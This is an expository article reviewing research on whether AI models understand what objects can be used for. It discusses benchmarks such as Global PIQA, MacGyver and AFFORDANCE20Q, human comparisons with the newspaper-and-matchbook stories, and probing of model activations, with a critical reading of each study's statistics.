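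Checks have found problems even in tests that people wrote by hand. In the final check of *Global PIQA*, native speakers changed 7.3% of the items written in their own languages, though some of these changes may not have corrected wrong answers. The researchers also dropped six of the 109 translated questions. One depended on the difference between melting and dissolving sugar, and at least 25 of the language varieties use the same verb for both. Bisk and colleagues found that some of RoBERTa's apparent mistakes on PIQA were correct answers that took a web search to confirm.

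People's answers aren't a perfect answer key either. In one EWoK item, a cooler is inside a car and Chao can't see the cooler. The researchers had labelled this plausible, but participants disagreed because cars have windows. In another, Chao turns around and a bakery that was north of him is now south. Participants often accepted this, although turning around doesn't change the bakery's compass direction.

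### What scores above 90% establish

If a model reliably answers a share k of two-option items correctly and picks at random on the rest, its expected score is k + (1 − k)/2, which reaches 90% when k is 80%. With four options, k must be about 87%. So a system that scores above 90% on Global PIQA has a great deal of usable everyday knowledge, or some other reliable way to find the right option. In 2019, Bisk and colleagues concluded that the best models lacked an understanding of some of the most basic physical properties. Leading models no longer fail this kind of question in English, whether or not that counts as understanding.

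Differences between high scores mean much less. If 5% of the answer labels in a two-option test are wrong, a model that is always right scores 95%, and one that scores higher has matched some of the wrong labels. The human score of 94.9% on PIQA is therefore a poor target. It came from a majority vote of crowd workers who had passed a qualifying test, and Bisk and colleagues expected models trained on large amounts of web text to surpass it eventually.

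A score above 90% also doesn't show whether a model recalled the answers or inferred them. Global PIQA's local items are meant to test facts that an average native speaker would know, and many of these are probably written down somewhere. Even an unusual item such as the outdoor pillow allows a shortcut, because a model can reject the tin can just by knowing that cans are hard.

These scores also don't show that training on text alone is enough, because developers trained GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on images as well as text. The models' success is therefore compatible with Bender and Koller's argument. To test that argument, researchers would need to compare models that differ only in whether their training included images.

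## Comparisons with human judgements of unusual uses

Few people have used a newspaper as a scarf, but most can tell that it would keep the wind off a face and that a matchbook would not. A model is less likely to have memorized an unusual use than an ordinary one, so unusual uses are a better test of whether it infers uses from an object's properties. Several groups have asked people and models to judge the same unusual uses, or to solve the same problems without the proper tool.

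### The newspaper and the matchbook

The method predates today's language models. In *Symbol Grounding and Meaning*, the psychologists Glenberg and Robertson (2000) used it to test the claim that a word's meaning consists of its relations to other words. They wrote 18 short stories, each with three alternative endings that differ by a word or two. In one story, Mike is on a windy street and can't afford a scarf, so he buys a ski mask, a newspaper or a matchbook to cover his face and avoid frostbite. The ski mask is the usual solution, the newspaper is unusual but workable, and the matchbook is useless.

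The claim they were testing came with a program, Latent Semantic Analysis (LSA). It builds a table of how often each word occurs in each of about 37,000 texts, then compresses the table so that each word becomes a list of a few hundred numbers. Words that occur in similar texts get similar lists. The program measures the similarity of two lists by the cosine of the angle between them:

cosine(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

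The cosine similarity of two word vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction and about 0 if the words are unrelated. A sentence's vector is the average of its words' vectors, so word order has no effect.

| Ending | Cosine of the object with "face" | Cosine of the ending with the rest of the story | Mean human rating, all 18 stories (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ski mask (usual) | 0.46 | 0.41 | 6.10 |
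| Newspaper (unusual, workable) | 0.06 | 0.38 | 4.32 |
| Matchbook (unworkable) | 0.03 | 0.42 | 1.31 |

LSA can't distinguish the newspaper from the matchbook because neither word tends to occur in the same texts as "face". A newspaper is suitable because it opens into a sheet wider than a face, but LSA's word counts don't record size. By the second measure, the matchbook fits the story slightly better than the newspaper. The 24 students who rated how much sense each ending made could tell the two apart. Their ratings correlated strongly with how easily they could imagine the scene (0.90 to 0.96), but not reliably with the cosines.

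Glenberg and Robertson concluded that readers link each noun to an object or a mental image of one, work out what it lets a person do, and check whether those actions fit together. People's success is the informative result, because it means they must use something that LSA leaves out. LSA's failure doesn't establish the researchers' conclusion, because they picked the objects so that its cosines would match, and any program would have failed on objects picked to make its scores match.

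The knowledge the students relied on could still be present in text. Glenberg and Robertson argued that the students had not simply learned these unusual uses beforehand, partly because the cosines were so low. But a low cosine means only that two words seldom share a context. Cyclists, for example, have long put newspaper under their jerseys to keep out the wind, and people have written about it.

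### Measuring a model's surprise

Jones, Chang and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *Distributional Semantics Still Can't Account for Affordances*, giving the 18 stories to BERT, RoBERTa and the largest GPT-3. In one story, Erik has been wading barefoot in a lake and dries his feet with his towel, his shirt or his glasses.

The researchers measured how unexpected each model found the object, a quantity called surprisal:

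surprisal = −log₂ P(word | its context)

As an invented example, suppose a model gives "shirt" a probability of 1/64 and "glasses" 1/1,024. Their surprisals are 6 and 10 bits, and the 4-bit difference means that "glasses" is 16 times less likely. BERT and RoBERTa filled a blank in place of the object, using the whole story as context. GPT-3's prediction for "shirt" uses only the preceding text, which includes Erik's need to get dry but not the later phrase "to dry his feet". The researchers therefore also measured GPT-3's average surprisal over the object and all the words after it.

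GPT-3 was the only model for which the unworkable objects were more surprising than the workable ones, and this held on both measures. It showed no reliable difference between the shirt and the towel. RoBERTa's surprisal separated the towel from the shirt but not the shirt from the glasses. The 123 students who rated the endings made both distinctions.

GPT-3's better surprisal measure explained 13% of the variation in those ratings, while a label recording whether the ending was workable explained 34%. Even the 13% figure may overstate the overlap, because surprisal could be predicting differences that have nothing to do with whether the object works. A more direct check is to include both surprisal and the label in the same analysis. Adding surprisal reduced the statistic for the label's contribution only from 45.7 to 36.8, so most of the human pattern remained unexplained.

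The comparison puts GPT-3 at a disadvantage in two ways. First, the researchers who wrote the stories decided which endings were workable, so the label is a human judgement. Second, surprisal measures how likely someone is to write a word, whereas the students rated whether a sentence made sense. Other good answers, such as "socks", can take probability from "shirt", as with the bathtub and the whirlpool bath.

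GPT-3's training data may also have included Glenberg and Robertson's stories, since they put them all on a public website and GPT-3 was trained largely on web text. Training on all three endings would not in itself favour the workable one, but any labels or discussion alongside them might have helped GPT-3 choose it.

Jones and colleagues left open whether more data and larger models would close the gap or whether people draw on bodily experience that text can't replace. They also note an earlier study that added people's ratings of how things look and feel to word statistics. The combination ranked these stories as people do, with usual uses first, then workable ones, then unworkable ones. That suggests LSA lacked perceptual information, but it doesn't show that people get this information from their senses.

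By 2023, critics were relying on more contrived cases. In one example from The Decoder's *Why ChatGPT and other language AIs don't know what they're saying*, GPT-4 preferred a cup with its bottom cut off to a lightbulb with its bottom cut off for holding water. The cup is an open tube, but the bulb can be turned over to form a small bowl. A single failure like this is weak evidence about later models, so sets of problems that people have also solved provide better evidence.

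### Choosing a substitute tool

In a 2023 study by Yiu and colleagues, people and models had to pick a replacement for a missing tool, such as something to draw a circle with when there is no compass. The options were a ruler (which people associate with compasses), a round-bottomed teapot (which would work) and a stove. GPT-4 chose the object that would work 75.9% of the time, compared with 95.7% for adults and 85.2% for children. When the question was which object goes best with the usual tool, GPT-4 scored 83.3%, close to people's 84.9%.

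*Reasoning about Affordances* (Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado, 2025) made the task harder with 20 new problems. Each offers two objects associated with the goal that don't work, one unassociated object that does, and one irrelevant object, so always choosing by association would score zero. For hammering a nail without a hammer, the choices include a screwdriver, a saw and a saucepan, and the saucepan is correct.

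In the first experiment, 100 people in Britain averaged about 86%. GPT-4o scored 12 to 14 points lower when it answered with only the name of an object, and 85% when prompted to judge each object separately before choosing. GPT-3.5 scored much lower with either prompt. The second experiment, with 296 people, added a version with nine options (one workable, four associated, four irrelevant) and a version that showed the four objects as photographs.

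| | Four options (%) | Nine options (%) | Four pictures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25 | 11 | 25 |
| People | 88.2 | 79.1 | 85.3 |
| GPT-4o | 81.3 | 71.0 | 83.3 |
| GPT-4o, judging each object first | 86.0 | not tested | 83.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75.3 | 65.3 | 47.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judging each object first | 81.0 | not tested | 59.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.7 | 35.3 | not tested |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 51.0 | 32.3 | not tested |

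When the four options were given in words, GPT-4o prompted to judge each object first was the only model whose score did not differ significantly from people's. When the options were pictures, GPT-4o matched people under both prompts, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell by 28 points. All four models are now well out of date.

Each of the 20 problems is worth 5 points, so the 2.2-point gap between GPT-4o and people is less than half a problem. A different set of 20 could easily change which of them scores higher. The researchers also treated repeated runs of a model as separate participants, though they acknowledge that the runs are not.

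The extra objects lowered people's accuracy by 9 points and GPT-4o's by 10. Some of this drop comes from the lower chance of a lucky guess. Assuming random guesses on every unsolved problem, the share that people actually solved fell from 84% to 77%, and GPT-4o's share fell from 75% to 67%. This correction is rough because wrong answers weren't random. For example, when asked how to take a hot cake out of an oven, Claude 3 Sonnet chose a saucepan lid in 14 of 15 answers, but the correct answer was a folded beach towel.

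The nine-option version also rules out a shortcut. A model could reject every option associated with the missing tool, since those are always wrong, and guess among the rest. That would score 50% with four options, about what GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Sonnet got, but only 20% with nine. Both models scored above 20% with nine options, so they must have had some ability to identify which unrelated object would work. GPT-4o scored 71%, far more than the shortcut would.

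The models' written explanations show where the weaker ones went wrong. When the task is to carry water without a glass, the right choice is a swimming cap. GPT-3.5 rejected it in 9 of 10 answers, in one case because it "is designed to keep water out rather than hold it in". That explanation correctly treats the cap as waterproof but overlooks that it would hold water if turned upside down. GPT-4o chose the cap every time.

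Both models did badly on one problem. To cut a cucumber into cubes without a knife, 80% of people chose a ruler, but both models usually chose a vegetable peeler on the grounds that a ruler isn't sharp. Gjerde and colleagues suggest that learning that a thin, hard edge goes through soft food may require handling such objects. That is plausible, but one problem is weak evidence, and text also contains many descriptions of cutting soft things with blunt edges.

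In the first experiment, 65% of people said they had solved the problems by picturing the scene, and 23% by reasoning about the objects' properties. Equal scores therefore don't imply that models and people use the same method. The problems may also not have been new to the models, because people often write about using familiar objects for odd purposes. On the test by Jiang and colleagues, which hides the object's name, models newer than GPT-4o still trailed people by about 20 points.

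### Improvised tools and problems with no solution

In a multiple-choice question, one of the objects always works, but a real problem may have no solution. The *MacGyver* dataset (Tian, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) includes some unsolvable problems. GPT-4 wrote the problems in stages, starting with a simple situation, adding details, such as an object's size or material, that ruled out an earlier solution, and then adding objects that don't help. Human checkers kept 1,683 problems and judged 377 of them unsolvable. Of the solvable ones, 82% require using something for a purpose it wasn't made for.

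In one problem, the solver must heat leftover pizza in a hotel room that has an iron, foil, a kettle, a hairdryer and some useless objects. GPT-4 suggested wrapping the pizza in foil and heating it with steam from the kettle. People suggested wrapping it in foil and ironing it, which is quicker.

The study compared answers from seven models with answers from 252 people, who together gave about six answers to each of 323 problems. Human judges marked the answers. A randomly chosen human answer was correct for 65.1% of the problems. Most models scored 35% to 42%, and none reached the human figure.

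The gap between GPT-4 and people changes when several answers to each problem are considered. The majority of the human answers were right for 79.3% of the problems, compared with 73.3% for GPT-4. GPT-4 was slightly better than the average person at finding a working solution. It scored lower mainly because it usually proposed a method even when a problem was unsolvable. Some other models, including Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, often declared solvable problems impossible.

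People and GPT-4 also failed in different ways, which similar total scores would hide. People tended to solve a problem perfectly or not at all, and did best with household tasks. GPT-4's answers were more often partly right or inefficient, and it did better than people with gardening and fishing, where specialist knowledge helps.

Tian and colleagues examined 200 GPT-4 solutions that human judges had marked as unworkable. The most common error, at 42.4%, was using a tool in a way that was physically impossible or that the tool didn't allow, such as stapling tape to broken glasses. Spatial errors, such as putting a shoe box inside a DVD case, accounted for 10.8%. Having GPT-4 check each step of its plan for feasibility reduced the share of unworkable solutions by 9.7 percentage points, and having it list what each object could do before planning reduced the share by 4.3 points. GPT-4 therefore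 had some relevant knowledge that it didn't use in its first answer. The human solvers also worked only from text and imagination, so being unable to handle the objects can't fully explain GPT-4's errors.

### Which way up the object is

An object affords some actions only in a certain position. A glass can roll only when it is on its side, and a chair must be upright for anyone to sit on it. Linguists call such a position a habitat. In formal notation, C → [π]R means that whenever an object is in configuration C, carrying out action π has result R. For the glass, C is lying on its side, π is a push and R is that it rolls.

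*Large Language Models Are Challenged by Habitat-Centered Reasoning* (Ghaffari and Krishnaswamy, 2024) compares 94 questions about affordances with 116 about habitats. An affordance question might be whether a solid block or a cardboard box can contain something. A habitat question might be which way the bottom of an upright coffee pot would face after a 180-degree turn. Two people answered every question and gave the same answers. The researchers then tested 11 text-only models and five that also received a picture.

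| | Affordance questions (%) | Habitat questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 32 | 48 |
| Best text-only model | 77 (LLaMA 3-70B) | 57 (UnifiedQA-v2) |
| Best model with pictures | 69 (LLaVA 1.6-34B) | 55 (LLaVA 1.6-34B) |

The habitat scores give no good evidence that any of the 16 models could answer habitat questions. A program that guessed on all 116 questions would average 48%, with a standard error of about 4.6 points. The best of 16 such programs would score about 56% on average, almost the same as the best model. Some questions are also needlessly hard to read. In one, someone places "an inverted mug" upside-down on a bowl, which could mean that the mug is the right way up again.

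Ghaffari and Krishnaswamy attribute the weakness to what people write. People often write about sitting on chairs, but rarely that a chair must be upright first, or that its legs point up when its seat faces down. This reporting bias also affects photographs, because photographers mostly show objects the usual way up. BLIP, an older vision-language model, associated the word "downward" with a chair's legs even when the photograph showed the chair upside down.

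Jones, Bergen and Trott (2024), in *Do Multimodal Large Language Models and Humans Ground Language Similarly?*, found a similar gap with sentences that imply an object's orientation without stating it. Someone who reads that a man hammered a nail into a wall will assume that the nail is horizontal, and people identify a picture of a nail faster if it shows the nail that way. The vision-language model ImageBind also rated the matching picture as closer to the sentence for shape (an eagle in the sky has its wings spread) and colour (coffee with milk is brown), but not for orientation or size. Even where the models' preferences went in the same direction as people's, they didn't fully account for people's responses. The test doesn't cover what anyone can do with the nail, but a model that can't tell which way an object is facing lacks information that the object's affordances depend on.

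### Shared knowledge or shared wording

A model's scores can resemble people's because the model has learned what objects can do, or because it has learned how people usually talk. Researchers try to separate these explanations with control items that keep the wording similar but change what is possible, or with items in which the more familiar wording describes the less feasible use.

As a control in their second experiment, Glenberg and Robertson used each object in one workable sentence and one unworkable one, so that no object could seem odd in itself. In one story, Kate is cleaning her kitchen after a party and can't reach the ceiling. It makes sense for her to push her broom into the air to get gum off a ceiling tile, but not off a floor tile. On her hands and knees, she can scrape beer stains off a floor tile but not off a ceiling tile. Forty students who judged how much sense the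 sentences made before judging how easy they were to imagine gave the workable sentences an average sense rating of 5.34 and the unworkable ones 2.25.

This control rules out the possibility that people were just reacting to strange objects. It would be weaker for a modern language model, because "ceiling" appears before "ceiling tile" in the sensible sentence, and a model that favours repeated words could get this item right without representing the room.

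A stricter test makes the impossible word fit the topic better than the possible one. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) does this with sentences such as "The cure for the disease was discovered by the", followed by "guest" or "medication". It would be unusual but possible for a guest to discover a cure, while a medication can't, even though the word is related to cures and diseases. The researchers tested 35 models, including versions of Llama 3 and Gemma 2, on 154 pairs of English sentences. The models usually ranked a typical possible ending, such as "doctor", above an impossible one. But when the possible word was off-topic and the impossible one on-topic, no model did better than chance, and many did worse. The pattern was almost the same for Mandarin sentences.

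In a family of models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, none performed above chance on these pairs at any point in training, and the larger models tended to get worse as training went on.

Michaelov and colleagues point out that the newspaper and matchbook stories could not have revealed this, because Glenberg and Robertson balanced how closely the workable and unworkable objects fitted the topic, so the wording favoured neither. GPT-3's success on those stories may therefore overstate how reliably it would separate possible from impossible uses when the wording favours the impossible one.

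Every impossible sentence in the study gives an inanimate thing a role that only a living one can fill, so the study doesn't test whether a model knows, for example, that glasses can't dry feet. It also covers only models that haven't been further trained as assistants, and it measures only their probabilities, which Hu and Levy found can differ from their answers to direct questions. The result does show that topic can outweigh possibility in a model's predictions, so agreement between surprisal and human ratings is weak evidence of shared knowledge unless the test has separated topic from possibility.

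The nine-option version of the substitution task makes it harder for a model to succeed by rejecting the obvious choices and guessing, and MacGyver's unsolvable problems catch a model that always proposes a solution. Neither control rules out that a model has read about the particular use. Changing the object itself would be a better check. Glenberg and Robertson point out, for example, that Erik could dry his feet with his glasses if they were a huge pair carved from sponge. Since the word "sponge" suggests drying, a full test would also need the reverse case, such as a towel sealed in plastic. A model that relies on the usual link between towels and drying would still choose the towel, while one that works from the material would not.

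## Tests that require inference from an object's properties

To infer that a towel sealed in plastic won't dry anyone's feet, a model must link a property (the surface doesn't absorb water) to an action (drying). Researchers tested such links separately in 2019. In 2026, Jiang and colleagues built a game in which the model never learns what the object is. Other recent work looks for these links in the numbers a model computes before producing its output.

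### Objects, properties and actions

In *Do Neural Language Representations Learn Physical Commonsense?*, Forbes, Holtzman and Choi (2019) tested whether models connect objects with properties (boats require fuel), objects with actions (people drive boats), and actions with properties (if people can drive something, it probably requires fuel).

Crowd workers looked at 220 photographs showing 1,024 objects of 80 kinds. They judged whether each object had each of 50 properties, such as being squishy or decorative, and chose verbs for what people do with it from a list of 504. The three verbs chosen most often were recorded as its actions. The photographs reduced ambiguity, since "bottle" alone could mean a glass drinks bottle or a plastic tube of shampoo. Workers also judged the same 50 properties for 514 objects from their names alone.

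The models received only words and had to decide whether pairs such as "plug in" and "uses electricity" went together. In the tests based on photographs, they trained on 64 kinds of object and then answered questions about the other 16. The researchers had no direct labels for pairs of an action and a property, so they linked the two through objects, checking whether a model could predict an object's properties from the actions that apply to it.

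The scores below are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of accepted pairs that are correct, and recall, the share of correct pairs that the model accepts.

| Link | Random | Commonest answer | GloVe word vectors | BERT | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object and property, name only | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Object and property, from photographs | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
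| Object and action | 0.51 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Action and property | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.40 |

Scores are highest for linking objects to actions, but they are weak evidence of knowledge. A program that always gave the most common answer for each verb scored 0.82, higher than the human expert. Models can also learn this link directly from text, because people write about driving boats.

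On actions and properties, BERT's F1 score of 0.37 is close to the expert's 0.40 when all pairs are pooled, but common properties dominate the pooled scores. When Forbes and colleagues calculated F1 for each property and averaged the results, BERT scored 0.25, slightly below random guessing at 0.26, while the expert scored 0.67. BERT got some properties entirely right and others entirely wrong. It did best on properties tied to use, such as being for cooking, and worse on those people perceive, such as smoothness.

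Some of the difficulty may come from the answer key. People pick up both teddy bears and cups, so whether "pick up" goes with "squishy" can't be answered without knowing the object. The human figures come from one expert's answers to 50 samples for each link, which is too few for a reliable average over 50 properties.

Forbes and colleagues concluded that only new designs, not more data, would give models this skill. Their evidence was that BERT did no better with words that are common on the web than with rare ones. But comparing words within one model is weak evidence about what a larger model would learn from more text.

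### A game that hides the object

Jiang and colleagues designed AFFORDANCE20Q as a version of Twenty Questions. The questioner, which is the model under test, sees eight candidate affordances, only one of which is correct for a hidden object. It asks yes/no questions about the object's material, shape, size or surface. A second model, the checker, rejects questions about use or category, such as "Is it used for cutting?" or "Is it a tool?", and questions that combine two properties. A third model, the oracle, has a description of the object and answers yes or no. The questioner may guess at any time and must guess after 20 questions. It loses if it guesses wrong or has three questions rejected in a row.

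The 1,009 games cover 454 objects and 59 affordances. They exclude affordances that no question about shape or material could reveal, such as a microwave's ability to heat food. A language model proposed which affordances each object has, and people checked its labels. When three other people relabelled 1,298 of the object-affordance pairs, their majority answer matched the published label 85.2% of the time.

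To measure how much each question helps, the researchers gave every affordance ten example objects. After each answer, they counted how many of a candidate's ten examples still fitted all the answers so far. A candidate's share is its count divided by the total for all eight. The information gain from a question, in bits, is

gain = sum over the candidates of new share × log₂(new share / old share),

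where a candidate whose new share is zero adds nothing.

Here is an invented game, with invented counts, about an all-metal knife. The right answer is "pierce through".

| Candidate | Start | "Is it made of metal?" Yes | "Does it have a pointed part?" Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pierce through | 10 | 8 | 7 |
| Store liquid | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Float on water | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Fold flat | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Bounce back | 10 | 1 | 0 |
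| Transmit light | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Ignite | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Sweep | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Each candidate starts with a share of 1/8. The first answer raises "pierce through" to 8/16 and "store liquid" to 4/16, for a gain of 1.125 bits. The second leaves seven piercing objects and one metal canoe with a pointed bow, for a gain of 0.71 bits. The questioner can now guess "pierce through" with some confidence. Asking next whether the object is smooth would gain zero bits if the answer fitted all eight remaining objects.

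The formula measures how far the shares move, whether or not they move toward the right answer. If the oracle had wrongly answered "no" to the second question, "store liquid" would have had the largest share, 4/8, and the formula would still have given a gain of 0.5 bits.

Jiang and colleagues describe three real games about a knife, all with the same right answer. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had enough evidence after three questions but used all 20 before guessing correctly. MiniMax-M2.5 had enough evidence after five questions but guessed wrong. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash received written rules about which properties allow which actions, it won after two questions.

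### What people and models scored

| Player | Games solved (%) | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
| Program that knows the answer and picks questions to confirm it | 100 | 2.5 |
| People | 64.2 | 10.7 |
| Program that only narrows the options | 51.2 | 4.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45.9 | 18.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41.4 | 17.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41.3 | 16.9 |
| GPT-5 | 35.5 | 14.5 |
| Fixed list of 20 questions | 24.8 | 20.0 |
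| Random guess | 12.5 | none |

The study tested 15 models, and the weakest, Nemotron-9B, solved 14.9% of the games. The eight open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters did about as well as a program that asks a fixed list of questions, or worse. The list consists of the questions that models asked most often, starting with whether the object is made of a rigid material. The program makes its final guess by a weighted random draw instead of choosing the most likely candidate, so its score probably understates what those questions can reveal.

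Models usually began with a question about material and moved on to shape. Their questions yielded useful information for about five turns, and later questions added almost none.

The average success rate across the 15 models was 55.2% for conducting heat, which a model can infer from the object being metal, but 3.8% for sinking in water. Sinking is harder to infer because it depends on the material, whether the object is hollow and whether it soaks up water. But difficulty alone would only lower the score to 12.5%, the rate for random guessing, so the models must have been biased against the correct answer.

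### Whether the winners recalled or inferred

As one check on whether the game prevents recall, the researchers named the object in 295 of the games and had models choose among the eight affordances immediately. Accuracy ranged from 54.6% to 75.6%, far above the same models' scores on those games with the name hidden. So models can often answer from the name, and hiding it removes that shortcut. A4Bench, a picture test, also removes object names, but its pictures still show the objects.

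However, a model that is given the object's name also doesn't have to ask questions, so some of the difference in accuracy may come from poor questioning. A cleaner test would give the model all the object's properties but not its name. If it then scored about as well as it does with the name, inference would not be the weak point.

Even with the name, the best model was wrong on about a quarter of the games. Some of these errors may come from debatable labels, since most people disagreed with the published label for about 15% of the pairs they checked.

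A model could also work out what the object is from the answers and then recall its uses. To test this, the researchers took games that four models had solved, showed each model its own questions and answers, and asked it to name the object. Qwen3-14B succeeded 3.5% of the time, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 5.5%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 8.5% and GPT-5 9.2%. This is good evidence that the models rarely identified the exact object, but it doesn't rule out looser forms of recall. A model that learns that something is thin, sharp and metal may answer from what it remembers about knives, razors and scissors without settling on one.

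In 30 games, the objects' properties were also changed, for instance by making a bladed tool soft and flexible. This made one of the previously wrong candidates the right answer, and the old answer stayed on the list as a distractor.

| Model | Original games solved (of 30) | Altered games solved (of 30) | Altered games in which it chose the old answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13 | 15 | 0 |
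| GPT-5 | 13 | 9 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 11 | 9 | 5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 6 | 15 | 0 |

Jiang and colleagues take the low figures in the last column as a sign that models reason from the properties they collect. But for three of the four models, the original and altered scores differ by only two to four games. The altered games also do little to tempt a model to rely on an object's usual properties, because a model that is never given the word "knife" has little reason to expect a sharp blade. A model told about a knife with a soft rubber blade would have to choose between the usual use of knives and the properties of this one, much as with the glasses carved from sponge.

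### Rules drawn from knowledge bases

If models lack general links between properties and actions, supplying those links should help. Jiang and colleagues built a program, KARI, that uses a language model to write rules from knowledge bases (databases of everyday facts about objects). KARI drafts a rule from one group of objects, checks it against others and adds an alternative wherever the rule fails. Its rule for piercing requires any one of a thin, rigid, pointed part, a tapered metal part, or a long metal cylinder. KARI produced 2,223 rules, and before each game the questioner received any that matched its candidates.

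The rules raised the scores of all eight open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters by 4 to 15 points, but lowered the scores of most of the stronger models. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 45.9% to 40.0%, and GPT-5 from 35.5% to 32.4%. Whether the right answer had a rule explains much of this. In the 67.4% of games where it did, models gained 17.7 points on average. In the rest they lost 25.0 points, because only wrong candidates came with rules.

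The gains may come partly from the mere presence of a rule rather than from models applying it, because right answers had a rule more often (67.4% of the time) than wrong ones did (about 48%). Picking at random among the candidates with rules would give the right answer about 17% of the time, compared with 12.5% for picking among all eight. When models were given the rules, the share of their guesses that fell on a candidate with a rule rose from about 56% to about 85%. Among open models, the gain was largest, at 34.9 points, when only one wrong candidate had a rule, and fell to 11.8 points when five did. Giving models the same rules with their contents shuffled would show how much of the gain came from the contents.

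### What else the score measures

Jiang and colleagues conclude that models are far behind people at reasoning from physical properties. Their results support a weaker claim, because a player must both ask good questions and draw the right conclusions from the answers.

The program that only narrows the options solved 51.2% of the games, more than any model, which shows how much questioning matters. It has the list of example objects and, without knowing the right answer, asks whichever question most reduces its uncertainty about the eight candidates. The comparison isn't fair, though, because the list gives the program a large advantage over a model that has to think up questions from scratch.

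The program also often chose the wrong candidate, even though it normally waited until one candidate's likelihood passed 0.9. This suggests the ten examples are a poor guide to the hidden object. The researchers calculated information gain from the same examples, so it is only a rough measure of a question's value.

People had trouble with the questions as well. Around turn 10, the volunteers tended to choose among the two or three remaining candidates, and some said they couldn't think of a question to separate them. The human score of 64.2% comes from five student volunteers who played 30% of the games, with a reported spread of 7.3 points. The 18-point gap between humans and Gemini 2.5 Pro is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain.

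The oracle, Qwen3-14B, also makes mistakes. It agreed with people on 93.4% of 300 sampled questions. Agreement was highest on material (98.0%) and lowest on size (84.8%), where the errors were often in comparisons such as whether the object is larger than a shoebox. If errors are independent and equally common throughout, a game with 18 questions has about a 70% chance of at least one wrong answer, which penalises models that ask many questions. The researchers then replayed the games of six models with GPT-5 as the oracle, which agreed with people 95.5% of the time. No score moved by more than 2.6 points, so the oracle's errors don't explain the gap between models and people.

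The checker had a larger effect on a few models' scores. It ended 36.4% of GPT-5-mini's games early, and excluding those games raises the model's score from 22.8% to 35.8%. The same correction adds only 1.6 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each reply also had a 512-token limit, which may have left models that reason at length too little room to plan a question.

Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 date from 2025, and much stronger models have replaced them. Scores for the newer models don't seem to be public, but a current model could well close much of the gap by inferring better or asking better questions.

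### Affordances inside the model

Besides asking a model questions, researchers can record its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes an input, and check whether they distinguish things that roll from things that don't. Most of this work uses models that take images.

Siva, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *What Objects Enable, Not What They Are*, trained a model to arrange its activations by function. They started from CLIP, which turns pictures and phrases into lists of numbers so that a picture and a matching phrase get similar lists. For each affordance they drew a line from the numbers for its opposite to the numbers for the affordance itself, such as "movable". The position of a picture on that line is

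position = (picture − opposite) · (affordance − opposite) / |affordance − opposite|²

The score runs from 0 for the opposite of the affordance to 1 for the affordance itself, and a picture that scores above ½ counts as movable. The researchers then fine-tuned CLIP on labelled pictures to move each picture's score towards the correct end.

| Model | Familiar objects and affordances (%) | New objects (%) | New objects and new affordances (%) |
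|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, untrained for the task | 48.1 | 59.4 | 40.0 |
| Fine-tuned CLIP | 94.2 | 86.3 | 60.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.9 | 79.4 | 82.5 |

The fine-tuned model did well on kinds of object it had not seen in training, so it had learned more than a list of which objects are movable. It did poorly on new affordances, so it had learned a separate distinction for each affordance in its training rather than a general way to infer an object's uses from its appearance. With only 16 labelled examples, though, its accuracy on a held-out affordance rose from about 70% to over 92%.

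GPT-5.4's advantage on new affordances may be smaller than it looks. ViLT, an older model, scored 22.8% on the same yes/no questions, well below the 50% expected from random guessing, which suggests that one answer was much more common than the other. The GPT models of all sizes scored between 81.5% and 83%, and a model that mostly gave the more common answer might do about as well.

In *Probing and Bridging Geometry-Interaction Cues for Affordance Reasoning in Vision Foundation Models*, Zhang, Li and Zhang (2026) froze each model and trained a linear classifier on its activations to mark which pixels of a tool a person could use to grasp, cut, scoop, contain, pound, support or hold with a wrapped hand. Because the classifier was linear, it could do little more than weigh and add up information already in the activations. The score is the area where the marked and correct regions overlap,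 divided by the total area they cover.

According to the paper's supplement, the classifier scored 0.670 on DINOv2, a model trained on images without any text, and 0.520 on CLIP. Adding estimates of surface direction raised CLIP's score to 0.581 but slightly lowered DINOv2's. Zhang and her co-authors conclude that the models' knowledge of affordances is based on object shape, and that DINOv2 already represents shape well. The original DINO doesn't fit this explanation, because it estimates depth and surface direction better than CLIP but had the lowest affordance score of the six models, 0.477.

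Another experiment tested whether a DINO model responds to the shape of a part or to the kind of object it belongs to. It compared the model's activations for a mug's handle with its activations for other pictures. When a picture showed only ring shapes, the model responded to all of them, whatever their material or colour. When it showed whole objects, the response to rings that weren't part of a cup largely faded. So the model represents the shape that makes a handle graspable, but the kind of object it recognizes can override its response to that shape. This is close to the contrast between inference and recall, in a model trained without text. The evidence consists of example images, with no count of how often this happens.

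Classifiers of this kind need controls, because they can learn things that the model doesn't represent. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) recommends control tasks, in which the same classifier has to learn arbitrary labels. If it learns those equally well, its success on the real labels is no evidence about the model. A classifier can also succeed by recognising a scene. To prevent this, *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026), a study of hazard detection on construction sites, uses 355 matched pairs of images and keeps both images of a pair out of training whenever it tests on one of them. A study of tools could similarly test only on kinds of tool that the classifier had never seen.

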